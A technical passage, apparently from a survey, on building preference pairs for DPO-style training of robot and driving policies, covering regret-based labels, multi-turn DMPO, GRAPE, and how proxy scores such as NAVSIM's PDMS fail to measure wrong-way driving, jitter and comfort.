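Averaging two slides is enough to reverse the direction of training. The correct log-odds are −1.9, the difference between the mean scores. Averaging four slides happens to match this value, and averaging eight overshoots it. With more averaging, the label becomes deterministic and the fitted gap grows without limit, which is the problem Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe for labels that never vary. To get the right gap, an engineer can average many rollouts and then draw the label at random, choosing the first action with probability $\sigma(\hat Q_1-\hat Q_2)$.

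Averaging over rollouts requires returning to the same state before each one. A simulator can do this easily, but with a real robot someone has to put the glass back or replace it if it broke. The average also depends on the policy that finishes each rollout, so a good first action can look bad if the current policy handles the next steps poorly.

### Labelling by regret

Another remedy is to label the quality of the decisions instead of their results. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two models of how people judge segments. The usual model adds up the rewards in each segment:

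$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1}r-\sum_{\sigma_2}r\Big)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are segments, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function as before. Knox and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this model with a car driving fast near a brick wall. In one segment, the car is about to hit the wall but has not yet lost any points. In the other, it avoids a crash but loses points for a scrape. The model favours the first segment, which has the higher summed reward because the crash comes after it ends.

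Their alternative uses regret, the expected score lost by not taking the best action:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\sigma_2)-\mathrm{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected score from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ is the expected score from acting optimally from $s$ onwards. Because $Q^*$ averages over possible next states, the regret of sliding the glass, $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, is $0.5-(-1.4)=1.9$ whether or not the glass breaks. Sliding therefore wins the comparison with probability $\sigma(-1.9)=0.13$. With these labels and a beta of 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of sliding by $e^{-19}$, the correct factor.

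Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world with deterministic moves. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with the regret model led to better policies. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on training and on how the interface words the question. An automatic score is less flexible, because if it rates a finished attempt, it rates the outcome, including the effects of luck. The regret and summed-reward models make the same predictions when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

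*Contrastive Preference Learning* turns the regret model into a loss for policies. It starts from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. There, the optimal policy satisfies $A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where the advantage $A^*=Q^*-V^*$ is the negative of regret and $\alpha$ sets how much the variety is worth. Replacing each advantage in the preference model with a log-probability gives

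$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)-\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can give later steps less weight. In the version with a reference policy, log-ratios take the place of the log-probabilities. With $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=\beta$, that version is the trajectory DPO loss. An engineer can therefore keep the same code and change only the labels.

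With regret labels, the two segments also do not need to start in the same state, because the advantage compares each action with the best one available in the state where it was taken. A segment does not score higher just because the robot started with the cup within easy reach.

The team tested the reference-free loss on six simulated arm tasks, using segments of 64 steps. With 20,000 segments and robot states as input, it did better on five of the six tasks than a method that first learns a reward function and then runs reinforcement learning. With camera images as input, training took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the other method. But the labels came from the value estimates of a controller already trained to succeed every time, and anyone who has such a controller can use it directly. With less accurate estimates, regret becomes another proxy score, as in Huh and Mohapatra's labels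 from a learned Q-function.

In a second test, the team used recorded data from simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 human preferences per dataset. The method did better than the reward-learning baseline on three of four datasets but scored 48.3 against the baseline's 71.6 on the fourth. The team suggests that the person who labelled this dataset followed rules fixed in advance, so the preferences may not have reflected regret. Labels from most automatic scores could have the same problem, because those scores are also fixed rules.

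### Multi-turn DPO with occupancy measures

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) propose a loss called DMPO for agents that act over many turns, in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. They argue that $Z$ depends on the current state, so it cannot cancel once two runs have reached different states. This is true for segments and for random environments, but for complete runs in a deterministic environment the intermediate terms cancel, as the sum over steps showed.

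DMPO replaces the penalty on the policy with a penalty on its occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that it spends on each combination of state and action:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=\frac{\sum_{t<T}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)}{\sum_{t<T}\gamma^t}$$

The optimal occupancy measure is then $d_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}/Z$. This $Z$ sums over all states and actions, so it is a single constant. A long run still adds up more copies of $\log Z$ than a short one, so Shi and colleagues divide each run's discounted total by the sum of its discount weights. The constant now cancels. So do the transition probabilities, which leaves

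$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\Big)$$

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

In practice, DMPO is trajectory DPO with smaller weights on later steps. With $\gamma=0.9$ and ten steps, the first action has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. The weights add up to 4.6 for ten steps and 9.7 for fifty, so a run five times as long has about twice the total weight.

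The derivation assumes that only one path leads to each state. This is true for a language agent, because its state contains its whole history. A robot can reach the same state by many paths, so the loss is then an approximation.

DMPO does not solve the problem of luck. The first action's weight is always 1, so the odds factor for the glass is still 58. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal occupancy measure may be unreachable in a dynamic environment, and describe their loss as a good approximation.

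The experiments compared DMPO with DPO on a simulated shopping site, text-based science experiments and text-based household tasks, using two language models of about seven billion parameters. Each training pair had an expert run as the preferred example and one of the model's own runs as the rejected one. When the rejected runs included some full of repeated actions or meaningless words, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons. Its gains were at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the larger of its two losses was 0.041. The clearest difference was on the science tasks, where DPO's results got worse quickly as the rejected runs got longer, while DMPO's held up.

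Removing the meaningless runs helped more than changing the loss, raising DMPO's average score by 5.2% on the shopping site and 11.3% on the science tasks. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to agents that work in a command-line terminal, using pairs of higher- and lower-scoring runs from the same environment.

### Whole trajectories on a robot arm

GRAPE is the main robot experiment with whole-trajectory pairs. Zhang and colleagues start from OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tune it on demonstrations. This score then ranks the arm's attempts at each task:

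$$R(\zeta)=0.01\,\log\pi(\zeta)+0.01\prod_i e^{-C_i}+2\,I_{\mathrm{success}}$$

The first term is the attempt's log-probability under the policy. In the second term, $C_i$ is the cost of stage $i$, such as grasping a grape or moving it to a bowl. A vision model locates key points in the scene, and a language model writes code that computes the costs from these points. $I_{\mathrm{success}}$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

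The algorithm pairs each of the top $m$ attempts with each of the bottom $m$, which gives $m^2$ pairs per task. In the experiments, the team sampled five attempts per task and paired the best with the worst. They trained on these pairs with the trajectory DPO loss and could then repeat the cycle with the new policy. In simulation, the first round brought the average success rate to 43.1%, and two more rounds raised it only to 44.9%.

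The stage costs should rarely change a ranking unless the code rescales them, although Zhang and colleagues write that the weights make the three terms contribute comparably. The example costs are never negative, so the product is at most 1 and the stage term is at most 0.01. A difference of 1 in log-probability counts for as much as that maximum, and two attempts with hundreds of tokens can easily differ by more. Yet removing the stage costs lowered success in simulation by about six points. The log-probability term also favours short attempts and whatever the policy already tends to do.

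For the real robot, the team trained on 30 of 75 attempts at 15 tasks, which is consistent with keeping the best and worst attempt at each task. They tested each model ten times on each of 30 tasks, some with new objects, backgrounds, actions or instructions.

| Training | Success on the real robot | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 32.3% | 29.5% |
| Step-wise DPO | 39.3% | 33.7% |
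| GRAPE, random success paired with random failure | – | 34.6% |
| GRAPE without the success term | – | 34.4% |
| GRAPE without the stage costs | – | 36.8% |
| GRAPE without the log-probability | – | 38.6% |
| GRAPE with the full score | 50.3% | 43.1% |

The real-robot gain over step-wise DPO is 11 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points from chance alone at 300 attempts per model. The simulation results also make it doubtful that trajectory comparison produced the gain. Comparing whole trajectories with randomly paired successes and failures reached 34.6%, hardly better than step-wise DPO's 33.7%. The other 8.5 points of full GRAPE's 9.4-point lead appeared only when the full score selected the pairs. The paper does not explain how the team labelled steps for the step-wise baseline. If those labels were poorer than GRAPE's, label quality could account for some of the difference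 attributed to the unit of comparison.

Changing the stage costs changed the robot's behaviour. Stricter collision costs reduced the real robot's collision rate from 53% to 30%. Stricter path costs shortened the average attempt from 142 steps to 126 but raised the collision rate to 58%.

Pairing the best attempt with the worst can also increase the effect of luck. If the arm delivers the glass five times under the reference policy and the engineer keeps only the best and worst attempts, many pairs contain two slides, which cancel out. In the remaining pairs, sliding wins 68% of the time instead of 60%, because sliding is the risky action and produces the extreme scores. At beta 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of sliding by more than 2,000 instead of 58.

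### Why another robot study found the opposite

Wu and colleagues found in FlowPRO that comparing actions in individual states worked better than comparing whole trajectories. Its success rate was 3 to 7 points higher on each of four two-armed tasks with both base models. They give two reasons. A trajectory label constrains only the sum of the log-ratios, so the signal for each state gets weaker as the trajectory gets longer. Long trajectories also need so much memory that training can use only some of their states.

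To calculate the first effect, suppose that the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by 0.1 at each of 50 steps. The total difference is 5, so the pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-5)=0.007$. A pair from a single state, with a difference of 0.1, has a weight of 0.475. Trajectory training therefore almost stops when each action has barely changed. A smaller beta delays this, so a comparison that uses the same beta for single actions and trajectories can put trajectories at a disadvantage.

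| | Zhang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Action tokens, with exact log-probabilities | Flow matching, with prediction errors |
| Pairs | Best and worst of five attempts, by automatic score | A policy's error and a human correction |
| Training data for preferences | 30 attempts across 15 tasks | 90 to 161 pairs per task |
| Trajectory loss | Plain DPO | Regularised loss plus supervised training |
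| Finer comparison | Single steps, labelling unexplained | Two short action sequences for the same state |
| Better unit | Trajectory, by 11 points | State, by 3 to 7 points |

The labels most likely explain the disagreement. In FlowPRO, an operator rewinds the robot to just before an error and demonstrates a better continuation, so the label shows where the behaviour went wrong. Most of the losing actions belong to the failure, and the correction supplies a better action for nearby states. Comparing whole trajectories discards this information. GRAPE's score is one number for a complete attempt, and copying it to every step would mark good grasps as bad whenever the robot later dropped the object. If two attempts have also drifted into different states, matching their actions by step number leaves a $Z$ at each step that does not cancel.

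The choice of policy may widen the gap. The sum of log-ratios is exact with action tokens, but flow matching estimates each term from random noise, and the errors accumulate over a long trajectory. Wu and colleagues' trajectory baseline also uses a different loss, their own regularised one with summed rewards, so they did not test GRAPE's method as Zhang and colleagues used it.

Neither study compares the two units using the same attempts, the same loss and only an automatic score for each complete attempt. Until someone does, the labels are the best basis for choosing a unit. Whole trajectories from a common start suit a score that is available only at the end, provided that luck has little effect on it. Single actions are the better choice if an engineer can restore a state and average the scores of several rollouts from it.

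## What a proxy score fails to measure

Engineers usually use a score to choose the winner of each pair, whatever the pair compares. A quality that the score does not measure has no direct effect on that choice, however much it matters to the goal. They mostly use five kinds of score.

| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator rules | Collisions, progress, comfort and similar properties of a simulated run | Anything without a rule, and differences within a rule's limits |
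| Distance to a human demonstration | How closely a trajectory follows a recorded one | Safe alternatives to the recording |
| Learned value function | Predicted future reward | Its own errors on actions unlike its training data |
| Costs written by a vision-language model | Progress through the stages of a task, distances between key points | Objects that the model misidentifies, and requirements without a cost |
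| Task success | Whether the final state meets a criterion | How the robot got there |

Scoring trajectories by their distance to a demonstration makes one recorded drive the only right answer. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the driving benchmark, criticises this measure for penalising safe trajectories that differ from the recording. Task success, by contrast, is too lenient, because any route to the end state counts. When Zhang and colleagues trained their robot arm for task completion, it put a box into a pot but hit an obstacle on the way.

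Vision-language models can also misread a scene. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, asked three models to estimate a simulated robot's progress in finding a laptop. One model's estimates rose too early, mostly because it falsely detected a laptop. Another's were unrelated to real progress. The best model's estimates still had isolated spikes, so the team discarded any estimate that differed too much from the median of its neighbours. Without such a filter, one bad frame could cause a failed attempt to be labelled as the preferred one if attempts are ranked by their highest progress estimate.

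Rules avoid this kind of error, but they are hard to write. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) gives the example of a speed limit that a driver may sometimes exceed to overtake. Limits for acceleration or time to collision are also hard to set, and the right limit for one property can depend on another property.

### The Predictive Driver Model Score

PDMS is the rule-based score with the most evidence about its gaps. NAVSIM gives the planner one set of sensor data and asks for a four-second trajectory. A controller then steers a simplified model of the car along that trajectory, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

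$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

*DriveVLA-M0* (2026) lists the values that each component can take.

| Component | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0, ½, 1 | 0 for hitting a road user, ½ for hitting a static object |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | 0, 1 | 0 if the car leaves the drivable area |
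| EP, ego progress | 0 to 1 | Distance along the route, relative to what a rule-based planner could safely cover |
| TTC, time to collision | 0, 1 | 0 if the car, projected forward at constant speed and heading, ever comes too close to a collision |
| C, comfort | 0, 1 | 0 if acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or turning exceeds a limit |

A candidate that passes every check scores $(7+5\,\mathrm{EP})/12$, where EP measures progress. Failing the comfort check lowers the score by 0.167, failing the time-to-collision check lowers it by 0.417, and leaving the road reduces it to zero. Among candidates that pass every check, only progress affects the score, so the one that drives further wins. If one candidate stops well short of a parked van (EP 0.7) and another rolls closer (EP 0.8), they score 0.875 and 0.917, and the second is the winner.

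*NAVSIM* tests how well PDMS predicts closed-loop driving, in which the planner repeatedly replans from the car's current position. Across 151 planners and 396 scenarios, PDMS agreed with the closed-loop score better than a score based on distance to the human trajectory did. The paper also acknowledges that PDMS does not account for traffic lights or stop signs, and does not count the car as at fault when it is hit from behind.

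A newer version, the extended score EPDMS, also multiplies by checks for driving direction and traffic lights. It adds lane keeping to the weighted average and replaces the comfort term with two others, one that also covers the car's recent motion and one that compares successive plans. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), EPDMS also stops penalising a candidate for breaking a rule that the human driver broke. In such a scene, the score does not favour a candidate that obeys the rule over one that breaks it.

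### Planners before and after optimisation

A score that ranks existing planners well may still be a poor training target, because optimisation produces trajectories that those planners never did. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing released planners before and after optimisation. The planners were optimised by reinforcement learning, by distilling a score into a network, or by searching for high-scoring trajectories at test time. None used DPO, so the study provides direct evidence about the score, but we can only infer what it implies for preference pairs.

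The table shows the average changes on the NAVSIM test set. Lane keeping falls when the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for too long. Heading jitter is the sum, in radians, of how abruptly the planned direction changes from one point to the next. An asterisk marks a change that failed at least one of the study's statistical checks.

| Planner | Optimised by | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
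|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | Reinforcement learning | +0.042 | −0.013 | −0.058 | +1.19 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | Reinforcement learning | +0.035 | −0.006 | −0.025 | +0.92 |
| Qwen-Drive | Reinforcement learning | +0.026 | −0.001* | −0.012 | +0.07 |
| DiffusionDrive, v1 to v2 | Reinforcement learning | +0.029 | −0.013 | −0.020 | +1.37 |
| NoRD | Reinforcement learning | +0.108 | +0.017 | +0.014 | −0.22 |
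| GTRS-Dense | Distillation | +0.010 | −0.004 | −0.009 | +0.02* |
| TOAD | Search | +0.001* | −0.004 | −0.008 | −0.14 |

ReCogDrive-2B's PDMS rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its lane-keeping score fell from 0.860 to 0.802 and its heading jitter more than tripled. NoRD, by contrast, improved on nearly every other measure while its PDMS rose much more, from a low start of 0.738. The share of its plans that avoided a zero score rose from 81.7% to 92.3%, while the progress score among those plans hardly changed, from 0.846 to 0.847. Almost all of NoRD's gain therefore came from avoiding collisions and road departures, which PDMS measures directly.

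NoRD also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving, which may have kept it from producing strange ones. Zhu and colleagues consider this explanation possible but have not tested it. If it is correct, choosing from a similar set would also help Shang and colleagues' planner.

To locate the gaps, Zhu and colleagues split the scoring of a requested trajectory $u$ into four steps:

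$$S(u)=G\big(h(m(T(u)))\big)$$

$T$ executes the request, $m$ measures the resulting motion, $h$ turns the measurements into component scores, and $G$ combines those into one number. Information can disappear when $T$ smooths out part of the request, when $h$ gives different measurements the same score, or when $G$ leaves out a component.

### Omitted behaviour

NAVSIM's software checks whether the car drives in the right direction, but PDMS gives the result no weight. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues built pairs of trajectories that differed mainly in the result of this check. They paired a trajectory along the centre of the route with a copy shifted sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres at the same speeds. They kept a pair only if both trajectories avoided collisions, stayed in the drivable area, made nearly equal progress and had the same time-to-collision and comfort scores.

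This left 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The shifted trajectories went 8.80 metres in the wrong direction on average, yet the mean PDMS barely changed, rising by 0.000019. If the score had been multiplied by a driving-direction term, as it is in EPDMS, the same trajectories would have scored 0.797 lower.

If these were preference pairs, tiny differences in progress would decide most of the pairs that were not exact ties. DPO treats the resulting labels the same as labels based on large differences. If each direction wins half the time, the labels cancel out and the policy keeps its original odds of driving the wrong way, but even a slight imbalance changes those odds. If the data repeatedly compare the same two trajectories and the wrong-way one wins 55% of the pairs, training at beta 0.1 multiplies its odds by 7.4. In the glass example, winning 60% of the pairs multiplied the odds of sliding the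 glass by 58.

In ordinary data the bias can be much stronger, because qualities the score omits are often correlated with ones it measures. Suppose that one candidate waits behind a slow car, with EP at 0.6, and another overtakes through the oncoming lane just before a bend, with EP at 1. If no recorded car is coming, waiting scores 0.833 and overtaking scores 1.000, so the label favours overtaking wherever this situation occurs. Random score errors partly cancel over many pairs, but this error is systematic, so the model learns it more reliably as more pairs are collected.

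TOAD's search results show a similar effect. TOAD generates many trajectories for a scene and refines those with the highest predicted scores. After one round of search on a set of difficult scenes, the top candidate's PDMS had risen by 0.008, but its driving-direction score had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91. An engineer who draws many candidates and picks the highest-scoring one as the winner is doing a simple version of the same search.

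When TOAD searched with a score that included driving direction, the direction score rose slightly, from 0.9933 to 0.9944 on the original scenes. That comparison used a different version of the planner and different weights, so the added component may not be the only cause. Even so, the result suggests that measuring an omitted quality is worth trying before anything more elaborate.

### Thresholds and ties

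The comfort component equals 1 for any motion within its limits. Zhu and colleagues found that motion exceeded these limits in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14%. On the difficult scenes, the largest comfort measurement in a scene averaged about a third of its limit for the three sets of trajectories they examined. Comfort therefore almost never affects a ranking, although it accounts for a sixth of the weighted average.

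The progress score can also be the same for candidates that travel different distances. A candidate gets full marks if it travels at least as far as the rule-based reference planner. If neither travels more than five metres, every candidate that avoids a zero gets full marks, whether it creeps forward or stays still.

These flat regions produce ties. DiffusionDrive v2 generated 800 candidates for each of 450 difficult scenes, and in 274 of the scenes several candidates with different heading jitter shared the top PDMS. The average tie contained about 147 candidates. Within these ties, heading jitter ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians and peak sideways acceleration from 0.98 to 6.29 m/s². Scoring with EPDMS reduced the ties only slightly, to 269 scenes with about 137 candidates in each.

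An engineer who asks for the highest-scoring candidate gets one of these 147, often the first in the list. If that is a jagged plan and the loser is a smooth one that made slightly less progress, the label marks the jagged plan as preferred. If the generator usually lists bolder manoeuvres first, picking the first one also favours them across many scenes.

Because the safety checks are thresholds, the faster of two candidates that both pass usually wins, even if it passes by a much smaller margin. Training on such pairs would move the policy towards the limits. A result from another simulator, nuPlan, fits this pattern. Reinforcement learning improved the closed-loop score of a planner called Plan-R1 by 0.034 with recorded traffic and by 0.067 with traffic that reacts to the car. Its average peak in forward and backward jerk also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ and from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³. The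 share of runs that passed the comfort check stayed above 98% throughout.

Zhu and colleagues tried three continuous comfort scores in place of the threshold, using trajectories that the planners had already produced. DiffusionDrive v2 kept its lead over v1 with all three. The score based on the worst comfort measurement reduced the lead most, to 65% of its original size on one set of scenes and 75% on another. All three still measured the car's motion after the controller had followed the plan, so they could not measure any roughness in the plan that the controller had removed.

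### Requested and executed motion

PDMS scores the path the simulated car takes, which can differ from the path the planner requested. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but in the executed motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

Zhu and colleagues also edited plans to see whether the score would change. Averaging each of DiffusionDrive v2's planned positions with its neighbours removed 70% of the heading jitter on one set of scenes and 74% on another. PDMS changed by −0.003 and +0.007, both within the margin of error. For Qwen-Drive, they smoothed the speeds along each path, which cut the largest planned speed change from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s² and changed PDMS by −0.0002.

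A rough plan is harmless if the real car's controller smooths it in the same way, but the label becomes unreliable if the controller behaves differently. In one scene, a visibly oscillating plan from DiffusionDrive v2 scored 0.979, compared with 0.874 for v1's plan and 0.878 for the human driver. A plan can score above 0.833 only if it passes every check, so v2's whole advantage came from progress. If a more exact controller reproduced the oscillation and the car failed the comfort check, v2's plan would lose 0.167 and score 0.812, which would make it the loser instead of the winner when paired with v1's plan.

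### Gains that reverse when the car replans

Execution matters more in closed loop, because each movement of the car affects the next plan. Zhu and colleagues tested five of the planners on 288 scenes chosen because an earlier planner had failed in similar ones. Each planner replanned every half second for four seconds. The simulator moved the car either with NAVSIM's controller and car model or exactly as planned, a condition called playback. Other traffic followed its recorded movements in both conditions. The table shows how much optimisation changed PDMS.

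| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

Optimisation improved three of the five planners under one method of execution and made them worse under the other. After reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive left the road in 27 scenes instead of 66 with the controller, but in 111 instead of 26 with playback.

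In an earlier set of playback runs, 82.6% of the optimised Qwen-Drive's stored plans predicted that the car would slow down. But the next plan, half a second later, usually set a higher speed for the same moment. In 196 of 287 scenes, all seven revisions raised the speed. In one of those scenes, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

If an engineer paired complete runs from Qwen-Drive before and after optimisation, the labels would depend on whether the simulator used playback or the controller. In the earlier playback runs, the optimised version scored lower in 153 scenes and higher in 76, but with the controller it scored higher on average. Pairs of single plans would probably not reveal the problem. When the team froze Qwen-Drive's first plan and switched from the controller to playback, the optimised version's score changed by only −0.005. Labels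 can therefore be right about each four-second plan while a policy trained on them drives worse once it has to replan.

The experiment does not show which part of the planned motion caused the reversals. It also covers only short, difficult scenes without reactive traffic, so the size of the effect on real roads is unknown.

### Adding the policy's own likelihood to the score

Some scores include the policy's own log-probability for a candidate, on the theory that a policy is more often right when it is confident. GRAPE's score gives this term a weight of 0.01. The term needs no simulator or human, but it adds no new information about the world because it rewards the policy for what it already tends to do.

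The closed-form solution behind DPO shows the effect. If $R(y)$ is the rest of the score and $\lambda$ is the weight of the likelihood term, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\;e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Two candidates with equal $R$ would keep their original odds without the term, but the exponent it adds exaggerates whatever preference the reference policy had. For example, a robot arm might pick up cups by the rim 60% of the time and by the handle 40% of the time, with both grasps working equally well. If $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, the optimal share of rim grasps after one round of training is 69%. When each new policy becomes the reference for the next round, the share rises to 84% and then 96%. If handle grasps are safer for hot drinks and $R$ does not measure this, training has nearly eliminated the safer grasp only because the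 original policy used it less often.

A small weight on log-probability gives less protection than it appears to from the formula, because a preference label records only the order of two candidates. If both attempts succeed and the other terms are equal, the more probable attempt is preferred whether the weight is 0.01 or 10. Log-probability can even outweigh success. In GRAPE, success adds 2 points, so a difference of 200 in log-probability cancels it. For attempts of roughly 1,000 tokens (about 140 steps at seven tokens per step), a failed attempt would outrank a successful one if its tokens were on average about 22% more probable and the stage costs were similar.

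Even so, the term helped in GRAPE, where removing it lowered success in simulation by 4.5 percentage points, probably because many improbable actions of a trained robot are mistakes. But experiments on language models show that rewarding confidence can also reinforce mistakes. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for confidence in its own answers, training it separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, whether right or wrong.

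On a larger set of problems, He and colleagues compared five rewards based on confidence or on agreement between the model's answers. In nearly every setting, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward based on agreement kept rising. Even in the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, which may be why GRAPE, with a few dozen attempts and at most three rounds, showed only gains.

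The form of the term also matters. Multiplying token probabilities, as GRAPE's log-likelihood does, favours short outputs, so the language model's answers became too brief. Averaging over tokens removes that bias, but the model then filled its answers with predictable, repetitive text. A robot arm might similarly hover in place.

Yong and colleagues found a similar limit in simulated household robots trained by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the policy for concentrating its probability on few actions, with a weight of 0.1 against 10 for completing the task. This raised success from 79.7% to 89.7% on a task where the robot had to find an object by its use, such as something to sit on, but performance collapsed when they made the weight too large.

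Reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward, so a small weight limits the effect of a confidence term such as likelihood. Preference labels record only which candidate scored higher, so even a small term can decide the label when the other scores are close. An engineer who wants to include likelihood in a DPO score can compute each label with and without it and keep only the pairs whose order stays the same. Likelihood can still affect which candidates enter a pair, but not which of them wins.

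## Choosing candidates and turning scores into pairs

After choosing a score, an engineer still has to decide which candidates to generate, how many to score and which to compare. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls pair construction the central design choice in preference-based driving methods. Two engineers using the same score can train quite different policies, because DPO learns only from the candidates that enter a pair.

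### Where candidates come from

The simplest source of candidates is the reference policy, because an engineer can generate and score them once, before training starts. But the policy's mistakes change during training, and the stored pairs do not contain the new ones. Candidates from the current policy stay relevant, but every new batch needs scoring. A planner with a fixed list of trajectories can avoid this repeated scoring. Shang and colleagues already use the PDMS of all 8,192 listed trajectories in every scene during their first training stage, so the DPO stage could look up the scores instead of running the simulator again.

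Sampling candidates from a policy is of little use if they are nearly identical. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, generated eight trajectories for the same scene and found that they differed by only 0.02 metres on average. They therefore searched a fixed set of about 16,000 trajectories for unsafe ones. For each scene, they kept those that scored zero on EPDMS and averaged 0.3 to 1 metre from the human driver's path. In 85.8% of the training samples, at least one trajectory met both conditions. Their loss pushes the planner's output away from these failures and does not use DPO pairs, but the same search could supply losers for DPO. However, the policy may already give such a trajectory almost no probability, in which case lowering it further hardly changes how the car drives.

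Engineers can also make candidates by altering a recorded trajectory. *CHOP* (2026) rotated the recorded paths of mobile robots in both directions and asked people to compare every pair of alternatives for a scene. It used the answers for imitation and to learn a reward, but they would also suit DPO. The engineer knows exactly how two such candidates differ. But if the unaltered path usually wins, the policy may learn to avoid traces of the editing, such as an unnatural first turn, instead of obstacles.

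People can also supply the better candidate, as the operators in FlowPRO did when they corrected a robot's error. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) automates this by returning a simulated agent to the step that caused a violation and asking it for a safer action. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses human takeovers of a self-driving car but does not form pairs. It treats samples from the six seconds before a takeover as bad examples.

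### Pairing recorded actions with the policy's own

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) combines recorded actions with samples from the current policy. It starts from simulated robot controllers trained for high reward regardless of safety, and from recorded trajectories with a cost for unsafe behaviour. A trajectory counts as safe if its total cost is below a threshold. For each task, the paper selects 100 high-reward safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones.

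DPO needs two actions for the same state, but safe and unsafe recordings rarely pass through the same state. Verma and colleagues therefore sample the second action from the current policy. They label the recorded action the winner if its trajectory was safe and the loser if it was unsafe. They don't score the sampled action, so it can be labelled the loser even when it is safer than the recorded one.

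At the start of training, the sampled action has no effect on average. Every pair then has the same weight of 0.5, and because probabilities always add up to one,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)=0$$

The first updates raise the probability of recorded safe actions and lower that of recorded unsafe ones, as if neither were being compared with a sampled action. The sampled action starts to affect the updates once the weights differ between pairs.

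Verma and colleagues count a label mismatch when one action in a pair is safe and the other is not. They report that the mismatch rate fell during training from about 70% to 62% on one walking task and from 54% to 38% on another. Taking the missing action from the nearest recorded state, where one existed, gave higher rates. Every correctly labelled pair also counts as a mismatch under this definition, so these rates do not measure the share of reversed labels.

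The final policies kept costs within the limit on 11 of 12 tasks, while the original policies exceeded it on all 12. Average normalised reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65. Policies that only imitated the safe trajectories averaged 0.57 and exceeded the limit on six tasks. The loss also includes a term for imitating the recorded safe actions. When Verma and colleagues removed it, costs fell further but the reward collapsed within 10,000 training steps.

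### One scene, several ways to pair

The choice of pairs can matter as much as the source of the candidates. Suppose a car follows a slower one along a narrow one-lane road, and the planner proposes seven trajectories. Candidate A passes every check and scores 0.9 for progress, so its PDMS is 0.958. Candidate D makes the same progress but fails the time-to-collision check, and candidate E leaves the road.

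| Candidate | Behaviour | Progress | PDMS | Distance from human path | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
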